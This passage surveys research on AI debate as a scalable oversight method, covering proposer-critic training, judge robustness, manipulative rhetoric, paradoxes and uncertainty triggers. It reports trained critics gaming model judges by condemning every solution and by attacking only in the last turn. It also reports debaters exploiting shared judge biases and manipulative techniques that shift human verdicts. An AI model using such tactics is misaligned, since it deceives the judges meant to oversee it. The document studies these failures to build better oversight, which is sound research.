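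Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to propose and criticise solutions to competition problems, with a smaller Llama model as the judge. Proposers became more accurate than they did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

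The proposer's accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the proposer loses most of its games, but its average reward is still four times as high for a correct solution as for a wrong one. Training breaks down when this difference in reward disappears. This probably explains the collapse in the runs without a word limit, since a proposer that loses nearly every game gets almost the same reward for a right answer as for a wrong one.

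Several differences in set-up could explain why the judge held up better for Kenton and colleagues, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments, to leave room for improvement. The Gemini model had harder problems and could still improve at both solving and criticising. Kenton and colleagues also adjusted all the policy's parameters and kept critiques much shorter. The critic having the last word can't fully explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in their main experiment.

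### Does the critic need training?

The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the pressure to win that training creates by selecting among a model's speeches, which takes less computation than training the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge then scored every exchange; the main judge was a smaller Qwen model. From these scores, the researchers could calculate what would happen if the proposer picked the highest-scoring of several solutions, or the critic picked the most damaging of several critiques.

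On programming problems, choosing the solutions that a judge working alone rated highest raised their approval rate but made them less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the critic choose its strongest critique instead of using an ordinary one barely changed accuracy. A rebuttal helped with programming and grid puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Giving the proposer extra room to think was more useful for those proofs.

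This suggests that the critic needs no training, whereas Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the two roles together is essential. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic was no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because reinforcement learning can teach the proposer a trick that works against the same critic on thousands of other questions, whereas choosing among 50 solutions to a question can only find an answer that happens to fool the judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this difference and suggests that a trained critic might start to help only under stronger pressure. The main experiments covered just 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small benefit.

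An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), found that training could make debates more informative for the judge. The researchers trained a small Llama model to debate stories that the judge couldn't read, with each debater defending an assigned answer. For each turn, they sampled two speeches, played out the rest of the debate, and made the model more likely to write the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts.

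After the debaters were trained, the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points, although the reward did not depend on which answer was correct. The debaters also quoted 96% more words from the stories. Consultants trained in a similar way became more persuasive too, but their training did not make the judge more accurate. Almost everything the consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

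The trained debaters' skills also transferred better to a different judge than the consultants' did. The correlation between success with the original judge and success with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned what persuaded one particular judge. Rebuttals again contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues think debate helped because the judge could compare two cases, and because each debater trained against a rival whose evidence could make empty claims look weak.

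### Rhetoric and human judges

These experiments trained debaters against model judges. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested whether rhetoric could also sway people. They used the detective-story debates described earlier, in which one debater accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. For each of four stories, they wrote one plain debate and 16 others in which one debater used a manipulative technique. In half of those 16, the manipulative debater accused the real culprit. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

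On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half of its debates would win almost 59% of them by using the techniques, whether it was right or wrong.

| Technique | What the debater does | Shift towards that side, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Uses early information to frame the rest of the case | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
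| Fallacies | Uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Uses technical or legal language that adds no substance | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Verbosity | Makes the argument longer | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. Only about 80 people saw each one, so the estimates are too imprecise to show which technique is most dangerous.

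Liu and colleagues also filtered the debates by their effect on model judges. They showed each manipulated debate to six models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict in favour of the manipulated side and none changed it the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training also selects arguments by reinforcing those that win, so the filtered debates may be a better guide than unfiltered ones to what a trained debater would produce.

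People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed order, with the true side first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap may reflect a strong preference for the first speaker, or the second pair of stories may just have been harder.

Noticing the manipulation may have helped people resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, all participants answered the question about manipulation after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it.

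### Protecting the judge

Word limits are the defence with the most direct evidence, since they stopped the critic from taking over in the Gemini experiment. But they leave too little room for complicated arguments and don't prevent other tricks. Software could remove bold type and capitals before the judge reads a critique, and check quotations against the solution, as Khan and colleagues did with quotations from stories. Checking quotations should catch invented ones, but not a false claim about what the question means.

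A stronger judge is harder to fool, but may still not be safe. When Wells and colleagues replaced the Llama judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, the new judge still rejected correct solutions more often as training went on, though the increase was more gradual. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained for long enough will find flaws in any fixed source of rewards, however intelligent. Using the strongest available judge also gives up the original aim of having a weaker supervisor check a more capable model.

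A weak judge can also make it hard for an honest critic to succeed. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using the correct answers, and it learned reasonably well. They trained another critic to bring the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn what would convince it.

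Using several judges might protect against the weaknesses of any one judge. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), show that systematic judging errors can let dishonest debaters win and argue that diverse juries could reduce the risk. If a trick fools each of three judges 20% of the time independently, it fools a majority only 10.4% of the time. If the same tricks fool all three, the figure stays at 20%, and training debaters to win will tend to find those tricks. Voudouris and colleagues therefore warn that shared biases can defeat a jury. Consistent with this, adding more copies of one model to Carro and colleagues' own panels didn't make the panels significantly more accurate. But their debaters weren't trained to exploit the judges, so the test provides little evidence about the worst case.

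How a jury combines its scores also matters. Suppose four judges give a solution 0.2 out of 1 and a fifth, which the proposer has fooled, gives it 1. The mean is 0.36, but the median is still 0.2. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves that one corrupted judge can distort ordinary polling without limit, and proposes an average that tolerates corruption in up to half of the panel. This doesn't help against a trick that works on most of the judges.

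Demanding evidence that the judge can check seems the most promising defence, because it makes persuasion depend less on style. Among the people who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This doesn't prove that looking for such evidence made them more accurate, because some of the four stories may have had clearer physical clues than others.

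Evidence can also look checkable even though no one has checked it. In an example from Arcadia Alignment, a program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point in a network. One critique tested the formula on a centre point connected to two others. It calculated 6, the same as the formula, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique calculated 4 for the same network, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

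The true answer is 5. The walker reaches one outer point on the first step. After that, every two steps take it back to the centre and out again, with an even chance of reaching the other point, so it needs four more steps on average. The judge was right to reject the program because the formula was wrong, but the counterexample that convinced the judge contained an arithmetic mistake. A critic could defeat a correct program with the same kind of mistake. Software that ran both calculations would have caught the error, so a designer who wants checkable evidence should have something other than the judge check it whenever possible.

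Many of the questions people would most like to debate have no verifiable answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to such questions, including questions of value, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

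## Can a debate settle a paradox?

Whether a debate can settle a paradox depends on the kind of paradox. Quine (1976) distinguished three kinds in *The Ways of Paradox*. A veridical paradox has a true conclusion that sounds absurd. A falsidical paradox has a false conclusion and a mistake hidden in the argument for it. An antinomy reaches a contradiction through reasoning that people normally accept.

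| Kind | Example | What resolves it | What a debater can show the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veridical | A man of 21 has had only five birthdays, because his falls on 29 February | A proof of the conclusion | The proof |
| Falsidical | A proof that 2 = 1 | Finding the mistake | The faulty step |
| Antinomy | "This sentence is false" | Giving up or revising a principle people rely on | That each answer leads to a contradiction |

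*The other ways of paradox* summarises Quine's account, in which resolving a veridical paradox also means explaining why its conclusion looked false. This matters in a debate because a judge who accepts a proof but still finds its conclusion absurd may return to the obvious answer.

Falsidical paradoxes suit debate. In Quine's example, x = 1, so x² = x. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives x² − 1 = x − 1, and dividing both sides by x − 1 gives x + 1 = 1, or 2 = 1. A debater only has to point out that dividing by x − 1 is dividing by zero, and the judge can check that one step.

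However, the debaters need the right concepts to find the mistake. Suppose Achilles runs at 10 metres per second and a tortoise with a 90-metre head start moves at 1 metre per second. Achilles takes 9 seconds to reach the tortoise's starting point, then 0.9 seconds to reach its next position, then 0.09, and so on. Zeno's argument depends on the assumption that infinitely many intervals must add up to an infinite time, but these add up to 10 seconds. Quine thought that the paradox must have been an antinomy in Zeno's day, when nobody had the mathematics to see this. Two debaters facing a new paradox today could also lack the concepts to resolve it.

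### The Monty Hall problem

The Monty Hall problem is a veridical paradox. A game show has three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door to show a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, although many people expect it to make no difference.

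The debater arguing against switching can say that two doors are still closed, so the chances must be equal. The other debater can list the three equally likely positions of the car.

| Car is behind | Host opens | Result of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3 | Loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Wins |

An opponent could reply that the top row contains two cases, one for each door the host might open. That makes four cases, and switching wins in only two of them. The honest debater must then explain that the four cases aren't equally likely. In 600 games, the car will be behind each door about 200 times. The top row covers about 200 games, whichever door the host opens in each, and switching wins the other 400 or so. A rebuttal is useful here because the misleading reply is almost as simple as the correct argument.

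The question also has to specify what the host does. If the host opens door 2 or door 3 at random, the car appears in about 200 of the 600 games. In the other 400, where a goat appears, switching wins only about 200. A debater could defend the wrong answer by assuming this version without saying so, much as some debaters exploited ambiguous questions in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

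The problem illustrates how a debate could work, but it is too well known to be a good test of current models. An unfamiliar puzzle of the same kind would be a better test.

### When "true" and "false" both fail

Now suppose the question is whether the sentence "This sentence is false" is true. If it is true, then it is false, because that is what it means. If it is false, then its meaning matches the facts, so it is true. Each debater can refute the other in two steps, and neither has a reply.

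A judge who must choose between "true" and "false" will therefore pick an answer that one of the debaters has just refuted. If the latest refutation tends to sway the judge, whoever speaks last will win. A verdict of 50% doesn't solve this, because it would suggest that one of the answers is right and the judge doesn't know which, when the judge has a reason to reject both.

The judge needs a third verdict, and philosophers have proposed several. *Liar Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) covers the main ones, each of which requires changing logic or the concept of truth.

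**The question is ill-formed.** The logician Alfred Tarski separated languages into levels, so that "true" at one level applies only to sentences at lower levels. Quine marks the levels with subscripts. "Snow is white" can be true₀, and "'Snow is white' is true₀" can be true₁. A sentence can't call itself false₀, because the subscript on "true" or "false" must be higher than any subscript in the sentence being described. This rule removes the liar sentence but also causes problems for ordinary remarks. If Ann says that everything Ben says is true, and Ben says the same about Ann, each remark would have to be at a higher level than the other.

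**Neither true nor false.** The philosopher Saul Kripke started with a language in which "true" did not yet apply to any sentence, then applied it in stages. It applies first to "Snow is white", then to "'Snow is white' is true", and so on until there is nothing left to add. The liar sentence never becomes true or false. But an opponent can respond with a new sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it is neither true nor false, then it is not true. That is what it means, so it seems to be true after all. Philosophers call this a revenge paradox.

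Graham Priest accepts that the liar sentence is both true and false. In standard logic, that contradiction would make every statement true. For example, if the liar sentence is true, then "the liar sentence is true or 3,607 is even" is also true. But the liar sentence is also not true, so 3,607 must be even. Priest therefore uses a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Critics object that this makes it hard to say that an ordinary sentence is true and not also false.

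A judge would have to choose one of these labels and also say which rules of reasoning to change, because in the logics that the encyclopedia discusses for the last two approaches, the formal claim that the liar sentence is neither true nor false is equivalent to the claim that it is both. The debate would then be about which principle to give up, and philosophers don't agree on that.

Proposer-critic debate may suit this question better than assigned sides. The proposer could offer a theory of truth, and the critic could try to construct a sentence that brings the contradiction back. A judge might be able to check such a sentence in a few steps. But if the critic found none, that would be only weak evidence for the theory.

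In a practical system, a more modest verdict that each answer leads to a contradiction may be enough. The judge should have to check both refutations before giving this verdict. Otherwise, it could become an excuse for avoiding any difficult question. Irving and colleagues wanted judges not to reward a similar excuse, the unsupported claim that nobody knows the answer.

Researchers could test this verdict without resolving the liar paradox. They could check whether a judge reserves it for sentences like "This sentence is false", while still calling "This sentence has five words" true and "This sentence has six words" false. No controlled test of one-versus-one debate on antinomies seems to exist, though a small or recent one would be easy to miss. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) uses similar puzzles about knights who tell the truth, knaves who lie and spies who may do either, but these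 have verifiable solutions, so they don't need a third verdict.

### Experiments on counter-intuitive questions

The closest experiment is in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023). Liang and colleagues collected 200 arithmetic questions, each with an appealing wrong answer. In one, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. It turns four times, because its centre travels around a circle with four times its radius, but the obvious answer is three.

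An affirmative debater answered first, and a negative debater had to disagree and give its own answer. The debate lasted at most three rounds, and a judge could end it after any round. GPT-3.5-Turbo played all three roles.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, asked directly | 26.0% |
| Reviewing its own answer | 27.5% |
| Reasoning step by step | 28.0% |
| Voting among several samples | 29.5% |
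| Debate | 37.0% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 51.0% |

Debate answered 15 more questions correctly than voting did. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine, so the result suggests but does not establish that debate is better than voting. Debate also generated about 2.5 times as much text as a single step-by-step answer. A designer with access to GPT-4 would have done better by asking it directly.

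Liang and colleagues also varied how much the debaters disagreed, from not at all to on every point. The task was different: translating Chinese sentences whose literal reading is wrong. One example literally means "eat up an enemy division", where "eat up" should be translated as "destroy". Some disagreement was necessary, but requiring it on every point did not produce the best translations. The researchers suspected that such debaters focused more on winning than on finding the right answer.

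Adding debaters made the translations worse. On a scale of 1 to 5, human translators rated them 3.69 on average with two debaters, 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. After reading about a tenth of the debates, the researchers concluded that the models forgot what others had said as the transcripts grew longer. Newer models handle long texts much better, so adding debaters may no longer have this effect. The result is also weak evidence about committees, because the extra agents were still debating before a judge.

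Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, retested the method on 50 arithmetic questions of the same type, again with GPT-3.5. With the best settings for each method, debate scored 52%, voting 56% and a single model 50%. But they had turned each question into a choice between two answers, so guessing would also score about 50%. Debate and voting differed by only two questions, so this test neither confirms nor refutes the original 2023 result. Smit and colleagues also found that stronger disagreement helped on these questions, unlike on medical ones.

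*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested one-versus-one debate on ordinary questions, using five models and seven question sets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and science. For every model, average accuracy was lower with debate than when the model answered directly, by 1.7 to 12.9 percentage points.

Both results make sense if an opponent sometimes corrects wrong answers and sometimes talks the judge out of right ones. Suppose debate corrects 20% of wrong first answers and overturns 15% of right ones. Accuracy would then rise to about 37% if 26% of first answers were right, but fall to about 63% if 66% were right. An opponent who has to disagree is most useful when the obvious answer is usually wrong.

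The proposed rule therefore depends on recognising trick questions in advance, and a model that can recognise them may already know how to avoid the trick. Questions with false premises raise the same difficulty. If someone asks why a bridge collapsed when it is still standing, two debaters may argue about the cause unless one of them is free to reject the question. There seems to be no controlled test of debate on such questions either.

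### Questions with no agreed answer

A question can be controversial and still be suitable for debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate helped people assess disputed claims about COVID-19, and the debaters relied mainly on evidence to persuade. But researchers could check whether those claims were true, which they can't do for many moral and philosophical questions.

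In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied debates on moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times and treated the most common answer as the model's own view. From 300 questions, they kept the 145 on which no model's view changed when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

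All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' views, since developers train many models on similar text in similar ways. When debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same side, regardless of which models were debating. That side may have had better arguments, or the judge may have favoured it from the start. The researchers thought the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

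When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. On a question with no agreed answer, this bias can decide the outcome, and no one can tell that the verdict was wrong.

GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing which model wrote them or what that model's own view was. It generally rated arguments as clearer and more relevant when a model was arguing against its own view, even though those arguments won fewer debates. A system that settled moral questions by argument quality could therefore reach different conclusions from one that used a judge's verdict on the whole debate.

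Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, argue that debate is most valuable on questions like these. A domain is defeasible if better reasoning could in principle defeat any position in it. In their system, agents with different philosophical outlooks challenge each other's claims, and a separate model judges every challenge and rebuttal. It scores both sides for logic and ethics, then combines the scores:

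score = w_L × logic + w_E × ethics

where w_L and w_E are weights that add up to 1. If one side leads by at least a set threshold, it wins the exchange. Otherwise, the verdict is "unresolved".

Suppose a challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.1. The verdict then depends on the weights given to logic and ethics.

| Weights | Challenger | Defender | Verdict |
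|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 0.80 | 0.50 | The challenge succeeds |
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.65 | Unresolved |
| Ethics only | 0.40 | 0.80 | The rebuttal succeeds |

A verdict of "unresolved" applies to one exchange, not to the whole question, and the defender then has to record a new uncertainty in its position. If the challenge succeeds, the defender has to weaken part of its position. The user can therefore see which objections remain open, which is more informative than a single verdict of "nobody knows".

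Giovannelli and Kent tested the system on whether free will exists, with one agent reasoning as an empiricist and the other as a supernaturalist. They ran ten debates with each of three settings for how much weight the judge gave to logic and ethics. The empiricist did better when the judge considered logic, alone or with ethics. The supernaturalist did better when the judge considered only ethics, although the arguments were similar. The debates showed how the judge's values affected the outcome, but they did not determine whether free will exists.

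The system also rates the overall strength of each agent's position, but this rating is not the probability that the position is true. With the default settings, it is the average strength of the agent's claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. One claim with a strength of 0.9 gives a rating of 0.45, while four claims with a strength of 0.7 give 0.56. An agent can therefore raise its rating by adding weaker claims. For a question such as free will, it would be more useful to run the debate under several sets of values and report which conclusions hold under all of them.

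## Does disagreement among answers show when to debate?

The half of the proposed rule about uncertainty relies on measuring how widely a model's answers vary. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples that give answer i. For three samples, this gives the values mentioned earlier. If two agree and one differs, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and

H = (2/3 × 0.585) + (1/3 × 1.585) = 0.92 bits.

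The entropy is 0 if all three agree and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if all differ.

Three samples give only a rough estimate of entropy. A model equally likely to give either of two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, but a quarter of the time its three samples will agree and the program will record 0. More samples reduce this problem but also raise the highest possible entropy, to 3.32 bits with ten samples, so the designer has to choose the threshold again.

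### Why answers scatter

The program also needs a way to decide which answers are the same. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" have an entropy of 1.58 bits if the program compares their wording, and 0 if it compares their meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and calls the entropy over these groups semantic entropy.

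Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning. The score is the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one, so guessing would give 0.5. The program that grouped answers by meaning sometimes separated answers that agreed. When a model gave a launch date as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the program counted two different answers, so a system that relied on it would have started an unnecessary debate.

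Even when the answers really differ, they can do so for several reasons. The model may not know the answer. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model in Farquhar and colleagues' work sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The question may also be ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of asking for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite in the continents but mafic rock under the oceans. Or the evidence may conflict, as with the same paper's question "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?"

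How useful a debate is depends on the case. If the model is unsure of a fact, one debater may be able to produce evidence for it, though looking it up would often take less effort. If the question is ambiguous, both debaters can be right, and a verdict for granite would hide the ambiguity from the user. The system should instead ask what the user meant or give both answers. If the evidence conflicts, the arguments may be more useful to the user than the verdict.

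Entropy barely distinguishes these cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with a score of only 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier using the model's internal activity scored 0.73. They also found that uncertainty scores were much worse at predicting errors on ambiguous questions than on clear ones.

### A test of the entropy rule

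Hu and colleagues compared debate with a vote among three samples on the 300 multi-step questions described earlier. In each debate, two agents answered, criticised each other's answers and made closing statements, and then a moderator gave the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with voting, while Ministral 3 8B scored 47.0% with debate and 49.0% with voting.

The averages hide a large difference between groups of questions. For Llama, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

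| Llama's three sampled answers | Questions | Vote right | Debate right | Wrong answers that debate corrected | Right answers that debate overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 65 | 17 of 61 | 18 of 66 |
| Two to one | 99 | 43 | 40 | 14 of 56 | 17 of 43 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 26 | 16 of 62 | 2 of 12 |

When all three answers differed, voting scored 16% and debate 35%. Part of this gap arose because voting had no majority to choose. Debate also used more computation, with seven calls instead of three and a median of 518 generated tokens instead of 26. Hu and colleagues did not test whether seven more samples and a second vote would have done as well.

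According to the paper's abstract, voting was unanimous but wrong in 66% of the cases that debate helped. The paper's table gives a lower figure. Of the 47 questions on which debate helped, 17 had unanimous answers, 14 had a two-to-one split and 16 had three different answers, so unanimous cases make up 36%. The 66% figure is correct only for the unanimous and split cases together, which is how the body of the paper uses it. A rule that starts a debate only when all three answers differ still misses two-thirds of the useful debates, but the samples disagreed in almost half of the ones it misses.

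Hu and colleagues conclude that high entropy shows where debate is safe, not where it is useful. Debate corrected between 25% and 28% of Llama's wrong answers in every group. The counts suggest a simpler explanation, that debate did better on the high-entropy questions mostly because the vote had answered few of them correctly, which left few right answers for debate to overturn.

Ministral's results support this. When its three answers differed (high entropy), debate overturned 9 of the 18 right answers, compared with 8 of 72 when they agreed. Debate still raised accuracy on the high-entropy questions because it corrected 14 of the 75 wrong answers. Entropy was useful because the model usually got the high-entropy questions wrong.

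Using debate only when all three answers differed gave an accuracy of 45.0% for Llama and 50.7% for Ministral. Out of 300 questions, Llama got four more right and Ministral five more than with the better of always voting and always debating. The 95% intervals for these gains run from −3.7 to +5.3 percentage points for Llama and from −1.7 to +4.0 for Ministral, so the gains could easily be due to chance. Choosing whichever method was right on each question would have given 56% for Llama and 58% for Ministral.

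Errors that a model makes every time are the hardest to catch. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 samples all have the same meaning as that answer. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced false answers, depending on the dataset, had zero semantic entropy because all their samples had the same meaning.

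Hu and colleagues tried to find these errors by asking Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong and giving it the chance to change the answer. Llama changed all 127 of its unanimous answers, including the 66 that were right, so the test could not help choose which questions to debate. The changes may reflect a tendency to give way under challenge or just the wording of the prompt.

### Other ways to decide when to debate

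Sampling three answers triples the number of model calls before any debate begins. Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, avoid this with a system, DOWN, that averages the probabilities of the word fragments in a single answer. If the average is above a threshold, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, three agents answer, read one another's answers and confidence scores, and answer again. On puzzles based on short stories, GPT-4o mini scored 57.1% with DOWN, using an average of 1.8 calls per question, and 57.3% when the agents discussed every question, which took six calls.

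The results with Llama 3.3 70B are harder to attribute to the trigger. DOWN made an average of 1.02 calls per question, and a discussion adds five calls, so at most about four of the 756 questions can have led to a discussion. Yet accuracy was 1.5 points higher than for a single answer, equivalent to 11 more correct answers. Most of that gain must have come from something else, such as a difference in the prompts.

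Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, found that models often give wrong answers with high confidence, sometimes higher than for right ones. Their system prompts a model to answer, argue for a plausible alternative, and state its confidence in each. A small classifier then uses 41 features of the text, including hedging words, to decide whether to start a debate. On school arithmetic problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 71.3% of the time by itself. Debating every problem corrected 19.1% of all answers but changed 14.0% from right to wrong, raising accuracy to 76.4%. The classifier sent only about 22% of the problems to debate. This corrected 16.2% of all answers and changed 2.7% from right to wrong, raising accuracy to 84.8%.

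It worked less well on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, where it started only about half of the debates that would have corrected an error. Fan and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers that sounded fluent and confident. They had trained the classifier on whether answers were right, not on whether a debate would help, which fits the idea that a good trigger mainly has to find likely errors.

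*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports a similar result for classifying how arguments relate to one another. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. Debate helped strongly when the first model's confidence margin was below 0.6. Above 0.8, 62% of the changes were for the worse, because a debater could make up a plausible case against a correct answer.

Disagreement between models may reveal errors that one model repeats across its samples. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examines the 5% of answers on which a model's samples vary least. Even among these, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

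Niu and Zhang (2026), in *ARMOR-MAD*, use this kind of disagreement to decide whether models should discuss a question. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus each answer the question, and the system skips the discussion if enough of them agree. When it skipped the discussion, the answer was right between 91% and 99% of the time on four sets of 200 questions. Overall accuracy was 2.5 to 15 points higher than with a vote among the same three models. When the researchers used the models' stated confidence instead of disagreement, accuracy on difficult mathematics problems fell from 65.5% to 51.5%.

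It is unclear which trigger Niu and Zhang tested. They say that two matching answers out of three are enough to skip the discussion, but their threshold is 0.67, slightly more than two-thirds, which taken literally would require all three models to agree. The system started a discussion on 83% of the difficult mathematics problems, which seems high if it did so only when all three answers differed.

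| Work | What starts the exchange | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Three samples from one model all differ | Two agents and a moderator |
| Eo and colleagues | Low average probability in one answer | Three agents, then a vote or a judge |
| Fan and colleagues | A classifier reads an answer and a self-critique | Two opponents and a moderator |
| Niu and Zhang | Three different models disagree | The same three models |

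Two of the four systems therefore start a committee discussion rather than a debate. Their results support holding some discussions selectively, but they don't show that two opponents should debate uncertain questions.

### Changing how strongly the models disagree

A system can also use disagreement to adjust an exchange already under way. In EVINCE, Chang has two models each list their five most likely answers with confidence scores. The second model receives the first one's list and argues against it. The prompt initially sets contentiousness at 90%, and the system lowers it as rounds produce fewer new ideas.

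A separate procedure scores the arguments and multiplies each confidence score by the score of its supporting argument. Suppose a model gives three diseases confidence scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the supporting arguments are scored at 50%, 100% and 50%. Multiplying gives 0.25, 0.3 and 0.1, or 38%, 46% and 15% after rescaling, so the disease with the best argument moves from second place to first. The system then averages the two models' lists, giving more weight to the model with the better arguments. On 304 medical cases, GPT-4 scored 82.8% alone and 87.5% when paired with Claude.

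Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, developed this into a system called MACI with two controls. One lowers contentiousness from 0.9, where the models challenge each other aggressively, to 0.5 or 0.3, where they build on points of agreement. The other gradually raises the standard for evidence the models may cite. The exchange ends when the models' predictions stop converging and their combined uncertainty stops falling.

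In one case, GPT-4o favoured dengue fever while Gemini suggested only a general viral infection. Their disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.56 to 0.02 in three rounds as Gemini moved towards dengue, the correct diagnosis. Disagreement would also fall if one model persuaded the other of a wrong answer, so the measure shows when to stop but not whether the answer is right. MACI also listed blood tests that could settle the question, which may be more useful than another round when the models lack information.

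On 1,500 cases, MACI was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 73.9% for a vote among 20 samples, and used about a fifth as many tokens. Its accuracy fell to 73.9% when contentiousness stayed high throughout and to 71.8% when contentiousness stayed low. This suggests that the models should disagree strongly at first and less later. Chang and Chang recommend the method for questions with at least 20 possible answers and think voting is usually enough when there are five or fewer. Neither EVINCE nor MACI is strictly a one-versus-one debate, because both models can change their answers.

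A discussion can also stop at a set level of entropy, as mentioned earlier. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, that level is

θ = H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n))

where n is the number of agents and H_max is the highest possible entropy. With four possible answers, H_max is 2 bits. The threshold is then 0.69 bits for three agents, who must all agree, and 1.25 bits for seven. A four-to-three split among seven agents has an entropy of 0.99 bits, so the discussion stops. A split of four, two and one has 1.38 bits, so it continues, although the leading answer has the same number of supporters and a clearer lead.

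With seven agents and ten possible answers, this rule gave Qwen 2.5 an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for a single agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule is of little use in a one-versus-one debate, because the entropy of two positions can only be 0 or 1 bit, and it is always 1 if the debaters have to defend opposite sides.

### When the right answer is left out

A debate between two answers can leave out the right one. Suppose a model gives four answers, and their chances of being right are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A debate between the top two will leave out the right answer 30% of the time, so even a perfect judge will be right only 70% of the time. Without a debate, the top answer would be right 40% of the time. The debate improves on that only if the judge chooses correctly in more than 57% of the debates that include the right answer.

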